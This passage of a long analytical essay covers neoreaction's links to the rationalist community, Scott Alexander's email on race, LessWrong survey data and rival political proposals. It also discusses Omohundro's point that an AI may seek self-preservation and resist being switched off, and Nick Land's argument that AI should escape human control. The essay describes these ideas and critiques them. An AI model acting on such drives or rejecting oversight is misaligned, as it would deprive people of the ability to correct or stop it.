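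The defender is right about forms of government. Alexander rejected monarchy in the rebuttal and again in the email, where he had no need to hide his views. Some of segyges's inferences are also far-fetched. Alexander mentioned that he liked Yarvin's theory that modern poetry is bad because universities expanded, and segyges suggests, with no support from the email, that he might have meant the admission of black students.

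On race, the words "probably partially correct" express a hedged belief, and the article he linked to was mostly about black and white IQ. This is hard to reconcile with his indignation in 2021 at the suggestion that he agreed with Murray about race, unless he had changed his mind. He could defend his 2021 statement narrowly, because the passage the newspaper cited was about poverty and because calling a view offensive is not the same as calling it false. But most readers would have taken him to reject the view.

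Alexander's other public remarks were more limited than the email. In 2017 he linked to an article about a "hereditarian left", whose members would accept that genes influence people's achievements but deny that this makes anyone superior. He said the label was about as close to a useful one as he was going to get. The article limited its claim about genes to differences within populations of similar ancestry, whereas the email was about differences between populations. According to one long-time reader, Alexander later came closer to the email in a review of a book by the political writer Richard Hanania, where he gave some HBD claims a "moderate probability".

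### The argument for open debate

Alexander also used the email to defend arguing with people whose views seem absurd. If a movement contains very smart people, he thought, it is almost always a mistake to dismiss it completely. He gave the example of Michael Behe, an opponent of Darwinian evolution. Alexander was sure Behe was wrong, but working out why taught him how little he knew about evolution. He thought that even if neoreactionaries were wrong about everything, they had forced him to think more clearly.

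In 2014, a LessWrong member gave a more practical reason for engaging with neoreaction. People had refuted creationism long ago, so nobody needed to go through it again, but neoreaction was fairly new, and if it was bad, somebody had to show why. In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021) took the New York Times to be arguing that rationalism was a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He said this was completely correct, in the sense that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk.

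Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote a book on neoreaction, thinks this badly underestimates the risk. In a passage the 2024 blog post quotes, she argues that white supremacists routinely exploit the community's tolerance of pseudoscience about race. She describes Alexander's readership as "extremely fertile grounds for white nationalist recruitment" and thinks even a neutral article about him could send people there.

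Some white nationalists did plan to draw people in through discussions of IQ and crime. A regular commenter on Slate Star Codex with an openly antisemitic username explained the plan on the site. The commenter wrote that most alt-right recruits had started out in another ideology, such as libertarianism, that applied the same principles to everyone. An appeal to white identity would mean nothing to them, so the commenter favored starting with IQ and crime, which they could accept without giving up those principles. The commenter expected some to stop there and others to go further. The comment is good evidence of what one recruiter hoped to do, but it doesn't show how often this worked.

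Alexander's figures also support part of Sandifer's case. If posts on neoreaction drew five times the usual interest, his criticism brought the movement a much larger audience than it could have found alone, and he told Brennan that the rebuttal might have inspired some of the recent press coverage. One LessWrong member had come across neoreaction only on that site, apart from one article that an amused friend had passed on, and thought the site gave a false impression that the movement mattered. Refuting a bad idea in public is easiest to justify when the audience already knows the idea, and some of these readers had probably not heard of neoreaction before.

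Rebutting neoreaction did put some people off it. One reader wrote that the rebuttal had kept him away for a while, although he was more impressed than he expected when he eventually looked into the movement. Nobody has counted how many readers Alexander dissuaded and how many he introduced to neoreaction, so neither side can show which effect was larger.

The email weakens the argument for open debate in another way. Debate helps people find the truth partly because they can see and challenge what each side believes. If Alexander thought neoreactionaries were right about heredity and kept this from his readers, they could not take it into account when he told them which parts of neoreaction were worth having. He would probably reply that he kept quiet because people punish anyone who discusses the subject honestly, as he complained in the email.

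### Alexander's later verdicts

Ten years after he first looked into neoreaction, Alexander tentatively decided that writing the rebuttal had not been worth it. In a retrospective published on Astral Codex Ten, he called the movement "stillborn". He thought it had attracted some decent people because they first met a few interesting ideas there and assumed they had to accept the rest. In his view, better movements had since taken up those ideas. Campaigners for new housing had shown that a democracy can still build things, he thought, and supporters of charter cities, new towns with their own rules, had found a way to make governments compete for residents without putting dictators in charge.

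Events had also weakened the case for autocracy. In the early 2010s, China, Russia and Dubai seemed to be doing well under strong rulers. Then Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine and, in Alexander's view, Xi Jinping mismanaged China's economy and committed genocide against the Uighurs. Alexander admitted that a few bad years for dictators proved little, and that the comparison might look different by 2030.

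In a later post, Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Scott Alexander was harsher about Yarvin but kinder to his early essays, which he described as "genuinely interesting speculations" on how to make autocracy safe. In them, Yarvin called for a ruler who owed nothing to voters, a board of directors who could remove him, and a patchwork of small states that people and money could easily move between. He also proposed weapons with cryptographic locks, so that the ruler could disable those of rebel troops and would never have to buy the army's loyalty. Yarvin had warned that without such safeguards, an attempt at autocracy would become a totalitarian state, which would be worse than democracy.

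In Alexander's view, Trump met none of these conditions. Trump had won an election, had no board above him and showed no interest in creating one, yet Yarvin now urged him to take more power. Alexander dated the change to when Yarvin's ideas "started getting close to power". That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement, in the retrospective, that neoreaction "went nowhere".

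## What surveys of readers found

Yudkowsky cited a count from LessWrong's 2012 survey as evidence that neoreactionaries were rare on the site. Alexander had started these surveys in 2009. They are a better guide than the comment threads to what ordinary readers thought.

In *Survey Results*, the 2009 write-up of the first LessWrong survey, Alexander thanked the people who had sent him manifestos instead of naming a party, and left them out of the count. From 2011 to 2013, readers could choose communist, conservative, liberal, libertarian or socialist, and the survey defined each term. Alexander reused the politics question on his own blog, where the wording in *SSC Survey* is "With which of these political descriptions do you most identify?"

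The percentages below exclude people who gave no usable answer, so some are slightly higher than the published ones. Communists never reached 1 per cent.

| Year | Respondents | Usable answers | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 138 | 45% | 38% | 12% | 4% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 1,053 | 33% | 36% | 28% | 3% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 1,155 | 31% | 37% | 28% | 3% |
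| 2013 | 1,636 | 1,594 | 27% | 36% | 31% | 4% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 1,456 | 26% | 29% | 40% | 5% |

Libertarians were the largest group in 2009 and had fallen to third by 2013. Their number mostly grew over that period, from 62 to 437, but their share fell because the number of other respondents grew faster. Between 2011 and 2013, the number of usable answers rose by 541, while the number of libertarians rose by only 85.

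The share of socialists jumped in 2014 mostly because the survey's wording changed. That year it offered "social democratic" instead of "socialist", with the same definition, and Alexander estimated that about eight percentage points of respondents switched from "liberal" as a result. The share of libertarians stayed almost the same.

### Why the libertarian share fell

One reader analysed the 2011 data and posted the results in the comments on *2011 Survey Results*. People with stronger ties to the site were more likely to be libertarians, almost entirely because they had been there longer. Reading more of Yudkowsky's posts or earning more votes from other members made no significant difference. The reader guessed that the long-time members had come from Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog, and that newer members included more people from outside the United States, who were more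 likely to be socialists.

If that is right, the site inherited some libertarian readers from Hanson and Yudkowsky's earlier audience rather than converting its readers to libertarianism, and the libertarians' share fell as the readership grew.

Readers from the Overcoming Bias days fell from 28 per cent of respondents in 2011 to 14 per cent in 2014, but this can't explain the whole decline in the libertarian share. If 45 per cent of them were libertarian throughout, as in the 2009 sample, then about 29 per cent of newer members were libertarian in 2011, and the older group's shrinking share would account for only about two of the seven points lost by 2014. The rest has to come from newcomers who were less libertarian than earlier newcomers, or from people changing their minds.

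The steepest drop, between 2009 and 2011, is the least certain. The sample of 138 people wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. One member, a libertarian socialist, said he had picked "socialist" in 2011 because the examples made clear that "libertarian" meant the American, pro-capitalist kind, but would have picked "libertarian" from a list without examples. A few dozen people like him would have noticeably changed the 2011 figures.

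Later surveys show how much results can swing when the sample is small. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports 186 respondents in 2022 and 558 in 2023. Libertarians were back in first place in 2022, with 34 per cent, according to *2022 Survey Results*. *What will be the most popular political affiliation in the 2024 LessWrong survey?*, a prediction market question, lists them at 25 per cent in 2023, behind the liberals. Their share in 2014 was almost the same.

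### What the label meant

Libertarians in the general American population lean right. The polling organisation PRRI found that 57 per cent of them called themselves conservative and 3 per cent liberal, and that eight in ten libertarian voters had backed the Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, in 2012.

Many of LessWrong's libertarians seem to have leaned left. Some of the surveys also had a longer politics question with more specific labels, and more people chose "left-libertarian" than plain "libertarian" in 2012 (102 to 91) and 2014 (192 to 164). A table of charitable giving in *2016 lesswrong diaspora survey analysis part four politics 2* shows the same order for 2016 (245 to 190). Some of the left-libertarians had probably chosen "liberal" or "socialist" on the short question, so the longer question didn't simply divide the same libertarians into two groups. An informal follow-up poll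 after the 2011 survey offered twelve categories, and only about a tenth of respondents chose the one for anarcho-capitalists and minarchists, who want no state or a minimal one.

In 2012 some respondents also took the Political Compass, an online test that scores people from −10 to 10 on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Of the 476 people who reported a score, at least three quarters were left of centre on economics, and at least three quarters scored −4 or lower on the social scale. So the typical respondent distrusted authority but was fairly comfortable with redistribution. Neoreactionaries would presumably score near the authoritarian end of the social scale.

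In the 2014 survey, 221 respondents were registered Democrats, 55 were registered Republicans and 26 were registered with the Libertarian Party, although 379 chose "libertarian" to describe their politics.

### Counting the neoreactionaries

The main question never had a neoreactionary option in these years. Before the 2012 survey, one member argued against adding "reactionary" because it would only split the very few conservatives. Alexander was reluctant to change an old question because he could then no longer compare results between years, so he put the new labels into extra questions.

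In the 2012 survey, 30 people chose "reactionary" on one question and 19 called themselves "Moldbuggian" on another. Yudkowsky gave the total for both labels as 30, which is right only if every Moldbuggian also chose "reactionary". Depending on the overlap, the true total is between 30 and 49, or 2.5 to 4.1 per cent of respondents.

A LessWrong commenter later put the neoreactionaries at 3 per cent "as of the last survey". That fits the 2012 and 2013 results if people who skipped the question are excluded. In 2012, when about a fifth skipped it, there were 30 reactionaries, or 2.5 per cent of all respondents and 3.2 per cent of those who answered. In 2013 there were 40, or 2.4 per cent of all respondents and 3.3 per cent of those who answered. The 2014 survey offered the label "neoreactionary", and 29 people chose it, 1.9 per cent of all respondents. The 2016 table shows 28 among 1,515 people,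 or 1.8 per cent.

The apparent decline amounts to a dozen people. Some neoreactionaries may have left the site, as a sympathiser reported at the time. The 2016 survey also reached well beyond LessWrong, to readers of Slate Star Codex and other offshoots, which may have lowered the neoreactionaries' share of respondents.

A few joke answers or missing responses can also distort counts this small. One respondent in 2012 favoured fascism only if he could be the leader, and the 2016 organiser planted fake answers to catch people who ticked everything. If five of 30 reactionaries were joking, a sixth of the count would be false. The count would be too low by the same number if five neoreactionaries kept quiet because they didn't trust the survey.

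A larger problem is that people can accept one of a movement's ideas without calling themselves members. In 2013 the survey asked people to rate several ideas and movements from 1, "not at all favorable", to 5, "very favorable". "Human biodiversity", the hereditarian claim from Alexander's 2014 email, averaged 2.7, which is slightly unfavourable. But at least a quarter of the 1,305 people who rated it gave it a 4 or a 5. That is more than 320 people, eight times the number who called themselves reactionaries. In 2014 the average rose to 2.9.

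So the count of self-described neoreactionaries is of little use to someone who worries about neoreaction because of its views on race. On other subjects, the readers' views were far from the movement's. In 2013 they rated immigration 4.1 and feminism 3.8 on average.

Alexander's Slate Star Codex survey handled labels better in one respect, because its question about identifying as neoreactionary was separate from the main politics question. A reader could therefore report being both a libertarian and a neoreactionary.

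### Readers, leaders and donors

The surveys were voluntary, and many important members did not take them. Alexander wrote in 2012 that he knew people who could plausibly be said to centre their lives on the community but had never taken the survey. Another member had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, while only about 600 respondents had ever commented at all. Some of the missing accounts were inactive, but the others belonged to active members whose politics the surveys did not record.

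Nearly half of the 2012 respondents were "lurkers", who read the site but never wrote anything. In 2014, only 102 of the 1,503 respondents had ever posted in its main section.

Many LessWrong readers were not especially focused on AI. In 2014, 16 per cent of survey respondents chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, fewer than chose an engineered pandemic. A survey of LessWrong readers is therefore only a rough guide to the AI-risk community, and a worse one to MIRI's staff, who would make up very few of the respondents.

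The 2014 survey offers a more direct test, because respondents gave their views on MIRI's mission. If worry about AI had been a libertarian or reactionary cause, supporters of the mission should have leaned that way. The published list of correlations, which goes down to about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, has no entry linking support for the mission with views on taxes, the minimum wage or human biodiversity. Supporters were slightly more in favour of a basic income (0.107) and abortion rights (0.102). Correlations that weak explain about 1 per cent of the variation, which suggests that readers' politics had almost nothing to do with whether they thought MIRI's work was worthwhile.

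Donations were distributed very differently from opinions. In 2013, respondents who called themselves effective altruists gave an average of $800 a year to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, while other respondents gave an average of $53. Effective altruists were a third of the people who reported their giving, and on these averages they supplied about 88 per cent of the money. In 2016, 100 respondents reported giving MIRI a total of about $142,000, less than the $250,000 that Thiel's foundation alone had given for 2014.

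Charitable giving in general was just as lopsided. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) had usable figures for about 3,500 employed readers. Their median donation to charity was $300 a year, but 13 people in the survey gave more than $100,000. Even if all 13 shared the same politics, they would have changed the survey's political percentages by less than half a point, so any question about what donors wanted has to be answered by looking at individual donors.

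### Two percentages from one overlap

A small share of readers can matter a great deal to a small movement. In an invented example, 1,500 readers answer a survey and 45 of them, or 3 per cent, are neoreactionaries. If the whole neoreactionary movement has 300 members, those 45 people are 15 per cent of it.

Both percentages describe the same overlap between the site's readers and the movement. The first is a share of the readership and the second is a share of the movement, which is one-fifth the size, so the second percentage is five times the first. The site's defenders can therefore truthfully call neoreactionaries a tiny minority of its readers, even though an unusual number of the movement's members read it.

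Readers who skip the survey widen the gap. If another 1,500 readers didn't answer and were just like those who did, the site would have 90 neoreactionary readers. They would still be 3 per cent of the site's readers, but now 30 per cent of the movement. A survey can therefore describe a site's readers quite accurately and still badly understate how much the site matters to a fringe group.

Whether the site was an important recruiting ground also depends on how many of the 45, if any, were neoreactionaries before they arrived. If 30 were, the site recruited at most 15 people, or 5 per cent of the movement and 1 per cent of the site's readers. Almost nobody on the site would notice so few, though the movement may have got no more recruits from any other source.

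The real figures are close to the invented ones. Alexander later estimated that the movement had "a few hundred" people. If that means 300, the 30 reactionaries in the 2012 survey would have been a tenth of it. But the estimate is a guess, and some people who ticked "reactionary" may have had no connection with Yarvin or Land. The published results also don't show how many of the 30 discovered the movement through LessWrong, as at least one member of the movement did.

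## The political ideas compared

Survey labels are a poor guide to how anyone wanted society to work, but the best-known writers in these circles set out their proposals at some length. Thiel and Friedman wanted to leave existing states, Hanson wanted betting markets to choose policies, Yarvin wanted the state run as a company, and Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on humanity's considered wishes. These proposals are superficially similar because none of them leaves policy to ordinary elections, but they differ a great deal over whose wishes count.

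### Exit in the 2009 essays

Friedman's *Beyond Folk Activism*, the lead essay in the April 2009 issue of Cato Unbound, began with a complaint about his fellow libertarians. In a small tribe, someone who disliked how the meat was shared could change the rule by winning over a few dozen people. Friedman argued that people still follow this instinct when success would require tens of millions to agree. He called the habit "folk activism" and admitted to it himself. He thought libertarians could not win elections, because at most 16 per cent of people shared their beliefs and because candidates raise money by selling favours that an honest libertarian would refuse to sell.

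Friedman's alternative was to treat government as an industry with too little competition. Starting a new country means winning a war, an election or a revolution, and moving between countries is difficult, so existing governments have little reason to improve. Seasteading was meant to make both easier. Building a floating platform would be easier than winning a war, and residents who disliked their government could detach their building and float it elsewhere. Friedman thought nobody could know the best form of government in advance, so he left the laws of these settlements open and wanted people to try many systems, including some that were not libertarian.

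Two other contributors raised practical problems. Brian Doherty, an editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, had found that few seasteading enthusiasts were firmly committed to living on the first platforms. He also thought a small free society would be safe only if enough outsiders objected to crushing it, which would require the persuasion Friedman wanted to give up. Jason Sorens, whose Free State Project moves libertarians to New Hampshire, worried that early settlers would provoke other governments, for instance by making illegal drugs. He advised the organisers to avoid internal democracy so that they could stop this, a libertarian argument for unelected rule based on caution rather than admiration for monarchy.

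Thiel was already funding seasteading when he wrote his reply, *The Education of a Libertarian*, best known for the sentence "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He argued that capitalism was unpopular with voters, and that the response to the 2008 financial crisis had been more debt and government. He added that since 1920 the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, two groups he called "notoriously tough for libertarians", had made "capitalist democracy" an oxymoron. He concluded that libertarians should escape from politics through the internet, outer space or the sea.

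This argument supports a narrower claim than the famous sentence does. If most voters dislike free markets, a democracy will probably not have very free ones. That claim depends on what those voters think, and free markets are only one part of freedom. Sorens, in the same issue, counted the emancipation of women among the century's "immensely important" advances in freedom.

After an angry response, Thiel added a clarification calling it absurd to suggest that women would lose the vote or that this would solve anything. He wrote, "I don't think any class of people should be disenfranchised". But he still had little hope that voting would improve matters, and he did not take back his claim about freedom and democracy. Although he had given up on democratic politics, he did not propose a monarch, a chief executive or any other form of government to replace democracy.

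### Voting on values and betting on policies

Hanson would keep elections but change what they decide. In *Futarchy*, he starts from the view that "Democracy seems better than autocracy", but he complains that democracies often adopt policies that well-informed people already know to be harmful. He thinks putting the experts in charge would not help, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts.

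Under futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. It might start with national income and also account for things like health, leisure and inequality. Anyone could then bet on how a proposed policy would affect the measure. If market prices clearly implied that the policy would raise it, the policy would become law.

Suppose the measure is an index that now stands at 100, and someone proposes a new port. One contract will pay a dollar for every point on the index in ten years, but only if the government builds the port. If it doesn't, the exchange cancels the trades and returns the money. A second contract works the same way but applies only if the government doesn't build the port. If the first trades at $104 and the second at $101, traders expect the port to add three points, and the government builds it.

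A trader who thinks the port would leave the index at 99 can sell the first contract at $104 and expect to make $5 on each one if construction goes ahead. If enough well-informed traders do this, the price falls below $101 and the government drops the port. People who know nothing about ports have a reason to stay out, since they will probably lose money. Hanson cites cases where market prices have predicted well, including election markets that beat opinion polls and an internal Hewlett-Packard market that beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales.

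The prices can mislead even if every trader is honest. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses what happens if new information appears after the prices are set and influences the decision. For example, everyone might expect the government to build the port only if trade booms next year. The first contract would then be expensive because it counts only in a boom, and the port might get credit for prosperity it did not cause.

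Another problem is that the index may omit things that matter. If the representatives leave out the treatment of prisoners, the market will approve cruelty to prisoners that raises the index by a fraction of a point. Voters could demand a better index, but only after noticing what was missing.

Hanson describes futarchy as ideologically neutral because it could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters wanted and what speculators thought would achieve it. A libertarian who expects speculators to favour free markets and a socialist who expects the opposite could both support the system.

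### The state as a company

Yarvin wanted to abolish voting by residents. In *Against political freedom* (Moldbug 2007), he called his system neocameralism, after cameralism, the governing philosophy of Frederick the Great of Prussia. He wrote, "To a neocameralist, a state is a business which owns a country." The residents are its customers, and its shareholders elect a board, with one vote per share, to hire and fire the managers.

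His explanation of why such a state would treat its customers well depends on a property tax. Every owner names a price at which anybody may buy the property, and pays tax on that price. Owners who set the price too high pay too much tax, and those who set it too low may lose the property. The state's income therefore depends on what people will pay to live there. If property is worth $500 billion and a contract fixes the tax at 2 per cent, the state collects $10 billion a year. If managers made the country so unpleasant that property lost a fifth of its value, the shareholders would lose $2 billion a year.

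Yarvin separated personal freedom, such as the freedom to trade or choose one's own medicine, from political freedom, meaning acts intended to influence the government. His ideal state would allow a great deal of personal freedom but no political freedom. Residents could say whatever they liked, because no group of them could change policy and so the state would have no reason to care. Yet in the same essay he defended Singapore's suppression of politics on the grounds that a government must be able to ban political organisations to survive, which means free speech in his state would last only as long as its managers considered it harmless.

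The property tax also protects some people better than others. It gives the state a reason to look after residents who make its land more valuable, but no comparable reason to look after someone too ill to work, who would be unable to protect themselves by voting.

Yarvin's historical argument is weaker still. He found it hard to imagine the First World War happening if Europe's old royal houses "still reigned and ruled". But the Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs were all on their thrones in 1914, and took their countries into that war with conscript armies. Yarvin could answer that Prussia had by then degenerated into what he called "quasi-democratic nationalist militarism". That answer would protect his theory from counterexamples, much as his classification of modern dictatorships as democratic does.

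The comparison with a company fails on the question of sovereignty. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* points out that a chief executive is not sovereign and operates under tighter constraints than many elected leaders. Cheated shareholders can take an ordinary company to court, but a sovereign company has no court above it. Yarvin's proposed solution was to put cryptographic locks on weapons, so that the shareholders' representatives could disarm a disobedient manager. Anomaly UK's blog post *Checked power* (2016) describes the locks as absolutely necessary for shareholders' votes to have any effect. The constitution would then depend on the locks working, and anyone who found a way round them could take over the country.

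### Could markets be trusted to rule?

In a January 2010 debate with Hanson, Yarvin attacked futarchy with an analogy from chess. In his reconstruction, written as Moldbug, people watching a game bet on who will win, and White chooses each move according to the odds. This can work if the bettors understand chess, the bad ones lose their money and leave, and none of them has any other stake in the moves. Someone with a large side bet that White will open with a particular pawn might deliberately lose money in the market to make that happen.

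Yarvin called the manipulator's outside gain X and the cost of moving the market Y. Manipulation pays whenever X is larger than Y. In the port example, if honest traders expect an index of 100 with the port and 101 without it, the port should not be built. A construction company that would make $50 million from building it bids the contract on the index with the port up to $102, expecting to lose $2 on every one it buys. If sceptical traders have enough money to sell it 5 million contracts at that price, the company loses $10 million and comes out $40 million ahead. If they can sell it 40 million, it would lose $80 million, so it does better to leave the market alone. Yarvin objected that nobody can know X or Y in advance for the decisions of a whole country.

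Hanson answered that manipulators attract opponents, because anyone who knows better can profit by correcting a distorted price. He said in *Reply to Moldbug* that theory, laboratory data and field data all suggested the problem was small. Yarvin replied that the theory assumed opponents with unlimited money, and that the experiments and real markets were merely cases in which Y had turned out to be larger.

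Yarvin wanted futarchy to meet the standard used for aircraft, with two or three independent proofs of safety. He was right that a list of successes cannot prove that manipulation will always fail. But Hanson did not need to prove that, because he was comparing futarchy with existing governments, whose decisions interest groups already influence with money.

Yarvin also objected that chess has a clear winner and government doesn't, and that any one policy's effect would be lost in the uncertainty about national income. Hanson answered the second point by comparing it to exercise: people can't predict the date of their death well, but they can still reasonably expect to live slightly longer if they exercise. On the first point, he agreed that national income was only a start. Measuring welfare remains difficult, but voters in an ordinary election also have to judge it, and they do so with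 less care.

In the debate, Hanson suggested starting with markets on whether a company should dismiss its chief executive, and relying on them more as they built up a good record. Yarvin opposed even this. In a follow-up, *PIPE shorting and Professor Hanson's head* (Moldbug 2010), he said he had found a real decision market that was being manipulated. A single example would show that manipulation happens, which Hanson had not denied, but not how often it succeeds.

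Yarvin did not hold his own system to the aircraft standard. A group owning 51 per cent of his joint-stock state could award itself a contract worth $100 million while costing the state $150 million. The group would bear $76.5 million of that cost and so gain $23.5 million by governing badly. This is Yarvin's own problem of X and Y, with shareholders in place of bettors. He told the audience that the way to play good chess is to hire a chess player, but he had also said it was unclear whether anyone alive knew how to govern well. If that is unclear, it is hard to see how the shareholders would recognise the person to hire.

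### An AI that acts on humanity's wishes

Yudkowsky's proposal concerns what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders could make it do anything they chose, a question the others did not ask. He published it in May 2004, three years after he defended the Sysop on the Extropians' list. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned that choosing the AI's goal was easier than building an AI that kept any chosen goal without wiping out humanity. He thought people neglected the harder problem because arguing about the goal was more fun.

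Yudkowsky began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky said that in another sense he wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting Fred's "volition".

The AI would work out the volition of humanity as a whole by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI should not count the murder among Fred's wishes.

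Yudkowsky's proposed AI would act only where people's predicted wishes agreed sufficiently, or "cohered". This would not be decided by majority vote, since a clear, strong preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. If human wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely. Yudkowsky revised some of these details within two days. He meant the whole arrangement as a starting point, which humanity's volition could replace with something else, even something without AI.

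The programmers would get no extra say, because Yudkowsky considered them "ordinary shmucks" who did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He also worried about moral mistakes that nobody had noticed yet. He wrote that Black Americans had been made to ride at the back of the bus within living memory, and that people now might be doing something that would horrify their descendants. An AI that permanently enforced one generation's principles would preserve such mistakes.

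Still, nobody votes in this system. An AI might act on a wish that Fred sincerely denies having. Yudkowsky saw the danger of people doing this to one another, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought an AI with a detailed model of Fred's mind would be different. Even if he was right, the people living under it would have no easy way to check the model. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, recommends the idea only to someone "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

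Yudkowsky's AI and Yarvin's chief executive would both hold enormous power without being elected. But the chief executive would work for the shareholders, who might be a few hundred rich people living elsewhere, while the AI would have to take account of everyone alive.

### Orthogonality, and why Land rejects it

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so an AI's goals need care however intelligent it is. An AI whose only final goal was to make paperclips could understand human morality perfectly well and have no reason to follow it. The thesis is that such an AI is possible, not that anyone will build one.

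An AI would probably find some of the same things useful whatever its final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed self-preservation, efficiency, creativity and acquiring resources among them. For example, an AI built to make paperclips needs metal and energy, and it can make more paperclips if nobody switches it off. This is why people in the AI-risk community think an AI could be dangerous without being malicious.

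Land accepted Omohundro's list of drives and claimed that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a passage that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. He argued that every final value in nature began as something useful for another end and grew until it was valued for itself. People enjoy food for its own sake, for example, because eating kept their ancestors alive. Land expected a superintelligence to examine whatever goal its makers had given it and eventually to care about becoming more intelligent.

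Land's post "Will-to-Think" reworks a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone killed. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thought Gandhi should take it. He argued that refusing means trusting something above intelligence as a guide to doing right, and that those who refuse will lose to those who don't.

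A commenter on *Book review* (jessicata 2024), a LessWrong review of Land's collected posts, objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what it would mean to preserve his values.

Land's claim about nature may well be true, but it concerns where values come from, and a value can outlast its original use. People who use contraception, for example, have kept the pleasure that evolution attached to sex and dropped the reproduction it was for. Land took humanity's indifference to spreading its genes as a sign that intelligent minds escape the goals that made them. Yudkowsky, as the review notes, cites the same fact to show how hard alignment will be. Both think a maker's intentions do little to guarantee what the creation will want, but they disagree about whether its own wants would deserve respect.

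The argument from competition also has a gap. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has good reason to become more intelligent, because it could then make more of them. Competition could therefore favour intelligence for a very long time without eliminating that goal. And if one AI got far enough ahead of the others, as Bostrom had suggested to Hanson in 1996, it would face no competition.

jessicata, who used to work at MIRI, rejects the thesis as Bostrom stated it, and agrees with Land that thinking changes people's values. But jessicata did not find Land's case against the possibility of a paperclip maker strong. The review also contains an unusual endorsement. After going through Land's basic premises, jessicata accepted the label "a neoreactionary in Land's sense", while mentioning having only ever voted for Democrats. That is evidence about one former researcher in 2024, and the review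 goes on to dispute a good deal of what Land says.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, releasing a superintelligence with badly chosen goals could destroy everything people value, so its builders must settle the goals first or not build it. Land thought such control was both futile and undesirable, and he wanted the process released. By the review's account, he called organising society to meet human needs "a degraded perversion".

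Yudkowsky had once believed something similar. In the 2004 paper, he recalled that at sixteen he thought he only needed to create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He called this "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" and said he did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty.

Some neoreactionaries disagreed with Land. Anissimov, a monarchist and the institute's former media director, argued that the economy must be subordinate to something beyond itself. He was applying to capitalism roughly the view of goals that the institute applied to AI. Land attacked his argument in a 2013 post, "Monkey Business", which treated ordinary human ends as the concerns of apes. Pollack, who discussed the quarrel sympathetically from a traditionalist position, ended up "with the monkeys", in agreement with Anissimov.

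### Heredity and intelligence

Some people in these circles also believed that human populations differ in average intelligence partly for genetic reasons. None of the proposals depends on this belief. Futarchy would work or fail for the same reasons whatever causes gaps in test scores, and Yudkowsky's AI would consult everyone's wishes regardless of IQ.

Critics of neoreaction disagreed about this claim, often called "human biodiversity". Alexander partly accepted it in his 2014 email while rejecting neoreaction's politics, but Sandifer dismisses it as pseudoscience. LessWrong's readers were also divided.

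Land took the idea seriously but did not think it supported white nationalism. According to jessicata's review, he associated the study of human biodiversity with cosmopolitan science and an elite chosen on merit, and doubted there was a single white race. In another post, he complained that cities attract talented people and then suppress their fertility. His belief connects with his view of AI, because he ranks living things by intelligence and thinks more intelligence is always better. Yudkowsky makes no such connection in his 2004 paper, where he values the lives and liberties of all six billion people then alive.

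Scientists broadly accept that genes account for part of the variation in test scores among individuals within a population, and that average scores differ between racial groups in the United States. It does not follow that genes explain the difference between the groups. If a gardener sows the same mixture of seed in rich soil and in poor soil, genes may account for nearly all the variation in height within each plot, while the soil accounts for the whole difference in average height between the plots.

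In 1996, the year of Bostrom's email about race and IQ, an American Psychological Association task force concluded that nobody knew what caused the gap between black and white Americans, and that no direct evidence supported a genetic explanation. Geneticists have since found many variants associated with test scores or schooling, each with a tiny effect. But genetic predictions developed from data on people of European ancestry are much less accurate for other populations, so they cannot justify ranking groups. The mainstream view is still that the evidence does not support a genetic explanation of the gap, and that differences in schooling, health, wealth and treatment are known to matter.

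### Which likenesses suggest influence

Dates, citations and possible common sources help to show which of the likenesses between these writers came from one reading another.

| Likeness | Earlier text | Citation by the later writer | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Yarvin treat residents as a government's customers | Yarvin, 2007 | Yes, on a reading list | David Friedman, Hirschman |
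| Thiel and Yarvin think democracy threatens freedom | Yarvin, 2007 | None in Thiel's essay | Hoppe and other libertarians |
| Hanson and Yarvin use market prices to judge a government | Hanson, 2000 | None in Yarvin's 2007 essay; he attacked futarchy later | Ordinary stock markets |
| Yudkowsky and Yarvin describe great power without elections | Yudkowsky, 2004 | None in Yarvin's 2007 essay | Much older ideas of a wise ruler |
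| Land and the AI-risk community expect AI to improve itself | The AI-risk community | Yes, in order to disagree | Science fiction |

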